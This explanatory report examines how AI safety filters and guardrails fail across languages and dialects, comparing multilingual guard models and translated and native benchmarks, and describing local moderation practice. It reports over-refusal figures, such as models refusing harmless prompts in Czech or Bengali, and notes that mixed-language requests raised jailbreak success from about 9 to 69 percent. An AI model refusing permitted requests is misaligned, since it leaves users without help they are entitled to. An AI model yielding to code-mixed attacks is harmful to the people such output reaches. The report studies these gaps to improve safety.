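Most of the dialect results look like shifts in how strict the guardrails were. None of the three text filters clearly blocked more harmless prompts and also missed more harmful ones in any dialect. NSFW-T blocked more harmless prompts in Chicano English but also caught more harmful ones, and OpenAI's tool missed more harmful prompts without blocking more harmless ones. Both errors increased only for PromptGuard with Indian English, where it spoiled twice as many harmless pictures and, according to one of the two picture classifiers, let through slightly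 more harmful ones (15.2 percent against 12.2).

A filter that raises more false alarms in a dialect may also be worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, which a fixed threshold can hide. NSFW-T flagged harmful prompts 56 percentage points more often than harmless ones in standard English, but only 32 points more often in Chicano English. If the developer raised the threshold for Chicano English until false alarms fell back to 156 per 1,000, the filter would probably catch fewer harmful prompts than it does in standard English.

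Language models that answer too many harmful requests often don't refuse many harmless ones, and vice versa. In tests by Aziz and colleagues, refusals of harmful requests halved in low-resource languages, while the models refused only 9.8 percent of harmless requests. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) reports that outside English, Llama 3.1 refused too few harmful requests, while Qwen2.5 refused too many harmless ones in all 11 languages tested.

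Over-refusal doesn't follow the amount of data either. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) gives refusal rates for harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones. The open model Olmo refused 47.9 percent of them in Czech but only 6.5 percent in Amharic, presumably because a model must be fairly competent in a language before a suspicious-looking word can trigger a refusal. A Llama model refused 25.0 percent in Amharic. Llama 3.1 also refused only about a third of the harmful requests in the low-resource languages that Aziz and colleagues tested, which included Amharic. Amharic speakers who use Llama are therefore perhaps the most likely to face a true dual curse, in which the model refuses harmless requests and fails to refuse harmful ones. The two studies used different prompts and possibly different versions of Llama, so this is only a lead to follow up.

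Extra safety training in many languages cut the Amharic figure to zero, which is evidence against the view that such training comes too late to help. Over-blocking of everyday questions may be rare to begin with. In *HealMed* (2026), a test of 400 medical questions in each of nine languages, GPT-4o refused six questions in Swahili (1.5 percent), eight in Zulu (2.0 percent) and none in English. The newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06 percent across all nine languages, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

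On this evidence, a group can certainly face both missed harmful text and wrongly flagged harmless text in different products, or in different parts of one product. It is well established that small open guardrail models miss harmful text in low-resource languages. A single guardrail could plausibly make both errors in the same language, but this has rarely been measured. Settling the question would require testing one system on pairs of harmful and harmless text in the same language, checked by native speakers.

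### From text models to image products

The only image generator in these tests is Stable Diffusion 1.4, with English prompts. Commercial image products may penalize dialect, but this is inferred from open filters and OpenAI's Moderation API, which may differ from the filters inside ChatGPT. They may also refuse fewer harmful requests in Yoruba or Tajik, but this is inferred from chat models. The direct evidence on commercial image products across languages is narrower. GPT Image 2 returned more hateful pictures from Chinese prompts than from English ones, and DALL-E 3 refused political prompts far more often for some places and languages than for others.

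The inference is strongest for products in which a chat model receives the request and can refuse it, because the product would inherit the model's weakness. It is weaker where the system translates or rewrites the prompt first. A filter that checks the user's own words has to handle Jamaican English, while one that checks only the revised prompt gets standard English, with any meaning the revision lost or added. A filter that checks only the finished picture doesn't process the dialect. Since Stable Diffusion drew harmful scenes about as readily in every variety of English, a good picture filter could catch much of what a text filter misses, but it could not help users whose harmless prompts the text filter had already blocked.

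## Whether multilingual filters and local knowledge close the gap

To make a filter work in more languages, a developer can translate its English data or pay people who know the other languages to write examples and review posts. Translation is cheap enough to cover a hundred languages at once. Local people know insults that no English collection contains, but employing them takes money and time in every language.

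### One filter for 100 languages

A *multilingual guard model* is a safety filter that judges text in many languages. *CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) describes one that covers 100 languages after training on 13. Bansal and Mishra, who work at the company Repello AI, started with XLM-R, an open language model already trained on ordinary text in 100 languages. Like the text encoder in an image generator, XLM-R tends to give similar numbers to sentences with similar meanings, even across languages. A filter that learns to recognize a threat from the numbers for Hindi may therefore recognize it in Marathi, a related language, without any labelled Marathi examples. This is called *cross-lingual transfer*.

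To choose the 13 languages, Bansal and Mishra machine-translated a set of harmful prompts into all 100 and averaged XLM-R's numbers for each language. They sorted the averages into eight groups with k-means, a standard method that assigns each item to the nearest group, recalculates each group's centre and repeats until little changes. They then chose one or two languages from each group that they considered high-resource. These included Swahili and Tamil, which Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025) class as low-resource in *Content Moderation in the Global South*.

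Bansal and Mishra took about 30,000 labelled English exchanges between people and chatbots, machine-translated them into the other 12 languages, and trained XLM-R to classify them as safe or unsafe. The larger of their two versions has 560 million parameters, far fewer than most chat models.

That version did nearly as well on translated tests as on English ones. It averaged an F1 score of 86.3 out of 100 on six English test sets. On translations of those sets into 11 low-resource languages that were missing from its training, it averaged 84.8, ranging from 82.6 in Icelandic to 86.3 in Javanese. It scored between 85.3 and 86.1 in French, Italian and Portuguese, which were also missing from its training.

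The gap is wider on some of the individual test sets:

| Test set | English | Hausa | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedTeam-2K (harmful requests only) | 82.8 | 87.6 | 88.4 |
| Aegis 2.0 (harmful and harmless text) | 85.2 | 78.3 | 79.8 |
| JBB-Behaviors (harmful and harmless text) | 78.1 | 71.5 | 68.6 |

CREST did better in Hausa and Thai than in English on RedTeam-2K, which contains only harmful requests, but clearly worse on the two sets where scores also reflect false alarms. It may flag more of everything in Hausa and Thai. The evidence is mixed, since it scored lower in both languages than in English on StrongReject, which also contains only harmful requests. False alarm rates for each language would show whether CREST is flagging more harmless text in Hausa and Thai.

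Training on a related language helped less than one might expect. A version trained only on Hindi scored 86.3 on languages from the Indian group and 85.1 on languages from the East and Southeast Asian group. A version trained only on Chinese scored 82.7 and 85.8. The related language therefore raised the score by 3.6 points for the Indian group and by less than 1 point for the East and Southeast Asian group. Training on both languages gave 87.6 and 87.4, though that version may also have been trained on twice as much text.

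The best result for transfer was in Sindhi, a language of Pakistan and India. The filter trained on Hindi scored 86.1 in Sindhi, slightly more than a filter trained on Sindhi itself (85.6), so Sindhi training data was unnecessary on these tests. But the Sindhi training and test data were both translated from English, so neither could have included insults that exist only in Sindhi.

### Languages claimed and languages tested

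PolyGuard, an open filter that Bansal and Mishra treat as the one to beat, covers 17 languages. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reports that it was trained on 1.91 million examples, 77 percent of them machine-translated from English. PolyGuard's developers also released about 29,000 test items with human-checked translations. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard is advertised for 119 languages and dialects. Such figures count the languages a filter is meant to handle, which may be far more than those in which anyone has measured its errors. The published tables for CREST give separate scores for 17 of its 100 languages, and all of those scores come from its developers.

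Mustafa and Wu report that DuoGuard's developers claim it covers 29 languages but tested it in four. Nearly all of the examples behind its training data were in English, French, German or Spanish. When Bansal and Mishra tested it, DuoGuard scored between 74 and 77 in French, German and Spanish, but 67 in Portuguese and 61 in Italian. They were testing a competitor's model and used machine-translated text. But a PolyGuard model of the same size scored about 85 or more in all five languages, so bad translations are unlikely to explain the lower scores in Portuguese and Italian.

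Some filters fail almost completely outside English. Mustafa and Wu cite RabakBench, a test built for Singapore, where people use English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil, often in one sentence. Amazon's commercial filter, Bedrock Guardrails, had an F1 score of 66.5 percent on Singlish, the local variety of English, and 0.06 percent on Chinese. It must have missed nearly all of the harmful Chinese text. Chinese has plenty of data, so the more likely explanation is that Amazon had not built or configured the filter for it. WildGuard's score fell from 78.9 percent on Singlish to 2.3 percent on Tamil, but this is less damning because its developers made it for English.

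### What translated tests miss

The main objection is that a translated English test can show only whether a filter recognizes harms found in English when they appear in another language. A Yoruba insult with no English equivalent will not be in the test, so a filter can miss it every time without lowering its score.

Translation also changes some of the harms in the test. *SafetyBench*, a Chinese and English benchmark, reports that ChatGPT refused to translate some unsafe text and altered other passages, so its developers switched to a commercial translation service. For *LinguaSafe* (2025), a benchmark in 12 languages, a language model rewrote the translations and people corrected them. This cut the error rate in the Bengali translations from 71 to 12 percent, according to Mustafa and Wu. Those were errors in wording, though, and an American insult remains American even when it is translated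 perfectly.

Human moderators have the same problem. Former Quechua moderators told Elswah and colleagues that they had to apply rules translated from English into Spanish and then into Quechua. Some harmful Quechua posts stayed up because the words had no Spanish equivalent and so broke no written rule.

Tests written in the language itself tend to find more problems. *LinguaSafe* cites research in which naturally occurring prompts drew significantly more toxic text from language models than translated ones did. Mustafa and Wu describe IndoSafety, in which models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe replies much more often when the prompts were in colloquial Indonesian, Javanese or Sundanese. They also cite FLAMES, a Chinese test built around Chinese values, where attacks on ChatGPT succeeded 53 percent of the time, compared with 1.6 and 3.1 percent on two simpler Chinese tests.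 Local knowledge alone can't account for a gap that large, because the FLAMES prompts were also written to trick the model. All three results come from tests of chat models rather than filters.

Some of the best evidence on filters comes from CREST's developers. They tested it on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a collection about harm in 11 cultures that includes dismissive descriptions of local customs and one-sided accounts of local politics. The larger version of CREST scored 56.8, about 30 points below its average on the English sets. The smaller version scored 69.4, and DuoGuard, which had done badly in Italian, scored highest at 76.6. Bansal and Mishra accept that the result illustrates the limits of translated data. But the text seems to be in English, since even an English-only filter could be tested on it, so CREST probably struggled with the context rather than the language.

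A second collection, IndicSafe, contains text from South Asia with labels that reflect local norms. CREST scored 81.8 on it in the original languages. On English translations of the same text, CREST scored 84.9, the English-only filter WalledGuard 88.1 and the larger PolyGuard 91.4. Translating a post into English and then using a good English filter may therefore work better than filtering the original. Translation adds a step and can fail to carry over an insult, but people arguing over multilingual training data tend to overlook this option.

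### Whether local data is affordable

Bansal and Mishra reply that transfer is the best option available while labelled text is so scarce. The cost and effort of producing such text give their argument some support. AfriHate, a collection of about 75,000 items in 15 African languages, required more than 20 institutions and outside funding. Professional translators earned between $19 and $54 an hour adapting the prompts for RTP-LX, which covers 28 languages.

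The reply is convincing for training data but much weaker for test data, because a test can be small. If a speaker can write or check 20 prompts an hour, 1,000 prompts would cost $950 to $2,700 per language at RTP-LX's rates, or $95,000 to $270,000 for 100 languages. Recruitment, second opinions and management could easily multiply that, and qualified speakers of some languages would be hard to find. The total would still be modest for a large AI company. A developer could train on translations and test on native text, and would at least know where transfer had failed.

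Of the 27 safety benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu reviewed, only seven focused on low-resource languages, and 18 made no real allowance for dialects or mixed languages. The count of 18 is approximate because a second reviewer who rescored a sample often disagreed about that category. Only five benchmarks systematically measured over-blocking. In one of these, CSRT, filters that flag statistically unusual text blocked 87.1 percent of harmless questions in Bengali and 97.9 percent in mixed languages.

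### Examples and categories from local people

When local people write the data, they can also decide what counts as harm. Thirty Bengali speakers wrote the 3,000 items in BengaliMoralBench, which include topics that a translated American ethics test would miss, such as etiquette during power cuts and the difference between *zakat*, the alms that Islam requires, and voluntary charity.

Local authorship does not guarantee good coverage. AraSafe collected 12,000 prompts from 110 Arabic speakers in eight countries, but about two-thirds of the contributors came from Egypt. In some of AfriHate's languages, the hate category has fewer than 200 examples. A filter trained on so few examples would probably learn little beyond the most common insults.

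Careful labelling may matter as much as the amount of data. In a hate speech competition that Mustafa and Wu describe, the best system scored 0.85 in Bodo, a small language of northeast India, and 0.81 in English. Annotators agreed much more often on the Bodo posts, but those posts were also easier to classify on average, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

Researchers can also use local judgements to retrain the model that writes the text. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) summarizes research in which annotators from several cultures chose which of two replies was better in their own context. After training on those choices, models gave far fewer replies that local people considered harmful, and often answered questions better. Banerjee and Mukherjee were among the researchers, and the summary gives no figures for the improvement.

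### What the 2026 review found

Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, conducted a systematic review of methods for making language models safer in such languages. They started with about 1,500 papers, narrowed them down partly with the help of a language model, and kept 50. The studies they describe changed the training data, the goal of the training, or a small part of the finished model. These are some of the results, with the figure for selective adjustment taken from Banerjee and colleagues:

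| Method | Tested on | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Filter trained on local and translated prompts (SEALGuard) | Southeast Asian languages | Stopped harmful prompts 48% more successfully than LlamaGuard |
| Filter with local harm categories and Singlish text (LionGuard 2) | Singapore's languages | Beat commercial filters across 17 benchmarks |
| Filter that writes out its reasoning (MrGuard) | Eight languages | Average F1 more than 15% higher |
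| Extra safety training for a chat model | Singlish | 99% less toxic output |
| Copying another model's refusals without checking them | High- and low-resource languages | Successful attacks rose by up to 16.6 points |
| Adjusting about 3% of a model's parameters (Soteria) | Ten languages | Safer replies in all ten |

The percentages do not provide a fair ranking of the methods, because they come from different models, languages and measures, and most were reported by the people who invented the method. They do show that the gap can be narrowed. The LionGuard 2 team found that adding crudely translated training text made their filter worse, which gives some support to using local data. But better translation also helps. In Hindi, a model trained on 40,000 carefully filtered translations did at least as well as one trained on 200,000 unfiltered ones.

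Lemofouet and colleagues warn that researchers have hardly validated these methods in African languages, and that the methods can do little for a language the underlying model handles poorly. Adapting an open model to a local language can also weaken the refusals it had already learned, even if the new training text is harmless. A team that trained a model on Wolof, for example, would need to repeat the safety tests afterwards.

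Safeguards remain weak against requests that mix languages, but this may be fixable. Banerjee and colleagues report that attacks succeeded about 9 percent of the time in English and 69 percent when the same requests mixed languages. The models seemed to give less weight to the dangerous words in mixed text, and a correction that restored this weight recovered about 80 percent of the lost safety.

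### Moderators who know the country

Elswah (2024) argues in *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media* that speaking Swahili is not enough to moderate it. For example, a Tanzanian who calls someone *shoga* may well mean "friend", while a Kenyan is more likely to mean "gay". The contractors in Nairobi that reviewed Swahili posts for Meta and TikTok hired almost only Kenyans. One former moderator said they guessed at Tanzanian posts or asked a supervisor, who was also Kenyan.

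JamiiForums, a Tanzanian discussion site founded in 2006, has people from each country review that country's posts, so Rwandans handle posts from Rwanda. Software removes spam and insults and hides posts that several users have reported, but a person makes the final decision on reported posts. Digital rights activists and users whom Elswah interviewed praised the results. Praise is weaker evidence than a measured error rate, but it is unusual in interviews about moderation, which mostly record complaints.

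JamiiForums is small enough to make this possible. It has about three million users, but most evidently read more than they write. In *How the "Swahili Wikileaks" built trust by breaking Big Tech's playbook*, Earp and Kramer (2025) report that 11 content managers handle about 500 submissions a day, or about 45 each. The managers also check facts and edit posts for clarity. Outsourced moderators for the large platforms told Elswah and colleagues that they had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day. Earp works for International Media Support, which has funded JamiiForums, so her account is friendly to the site.

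Elswah and colleagues cite a figure of more than 15,000 outsourced moderators for Facebook, who review about 3 million posts a day. At JamiiForums' staffing level, the same work would take 66,000 people. That estimate is probably too high, because Facebook would not need to edit posts or check every fact, but even half as many would be a large increase. JamiiForums depends mainly on grants from foundations and government agencies. It would be easier for a big platform to match moderators to countries and give them more time for posts they find hard than to copy JamiiForums' staffing ratio.

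### When local norms silence people

Local rules can also restrict speech that global rules would protect. Elswah and colleagues found that Meta, X and YouTube applied largely the same policies everywhere, while TikTok adjusted some of its rules by region. TikTok's moderators would remove a video of a woman in short sleeves if it came from a Gulf country, but allow it if it came from Tunisia. Elswah and colleagues warn that this approach can suppress posts about women's rights, LGBTQ+ people and politics when they conflict with national values. A Saudi woman who wants to challenge the dress code may find TikTok's rule oppressive, even if a Tunisian woman finds it sensible.

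Global rules also fail some users. Tamil users complained that platforms left caste-based harassment online because policies written in the United States did not list caste. The local approach would have fixed that omission, but it also led an Indian company to ban criticism in Tamil, though not in other Indian languages, of Periyar, a thinker whom many people in southern India revere.

Lists of harm written by local researchers carry a similar risk. IndoSafety's seven Indonesian categories include regional separatism and misinterpretation of Pancasila, the country's official philosophy. A filter trained on a broad definition of separatism might block peaceful support for Papuan independence along with dangerous incitement to violence against another region. One safeguard would be to let local people decide what a word means in their country, but not which minorities the rules protect.

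JamiiForums tries to protect unpopular speakers. Its software hides any post that users report at least three times, but staff restore the post if they think the reports were meant to silence a minority or a political opponent. A team member told Elswah that the site also refuses many demands from officials to remove posts, because its staff understand the officials' motives.

A company within reach of the government can be punished for that independence. On September 6, 2025, less than eight weeks before a general election, Tanzania's communications regulator blocked JamiiForums and suspended its licence for 90 days, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Tanzanian authorities suspend online forum for 90 days, weeks ahead of election* (2025). A summary by the development organization Hivos says the regulator complained, among other things, that JamiiForums had failed to moderate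 user posts the regulator considered offensive to the president and contrary to national values. A foreign platform with no office in Tanzania would have been harder to punish, though the government could still have blocked it.

### What developers disclose about image safeguards

Nearly all of this evidence is about text. Of the 37 benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu reviewed, 34 test only text, and only one tests safety with pictures and text together, in ten languages. The same methods might improve an image generator's text filter, but they may not improve a picture filter, because a local symbol in a picture has no words to translate.

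Users depend heavily on what developers publish. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 gives safety results by policy area, so a single score for hate could hide a failure in one language. To rule that out, a developer would have to publish detection and false alarm rates for each language and say who wrote the prompts.

Developers of chat models have often advertised support for many languages without reporting safety work in them. In a 2025 count of top-ranked models with published system reports, 20 of 24 supported a wide range of languages, but only five of the reports described both safety training and tests with deliberate attacks in multiple languages. A long list of supported languages is therefore no evidence that an image product built on such a model refuses hateful requests in all of them.
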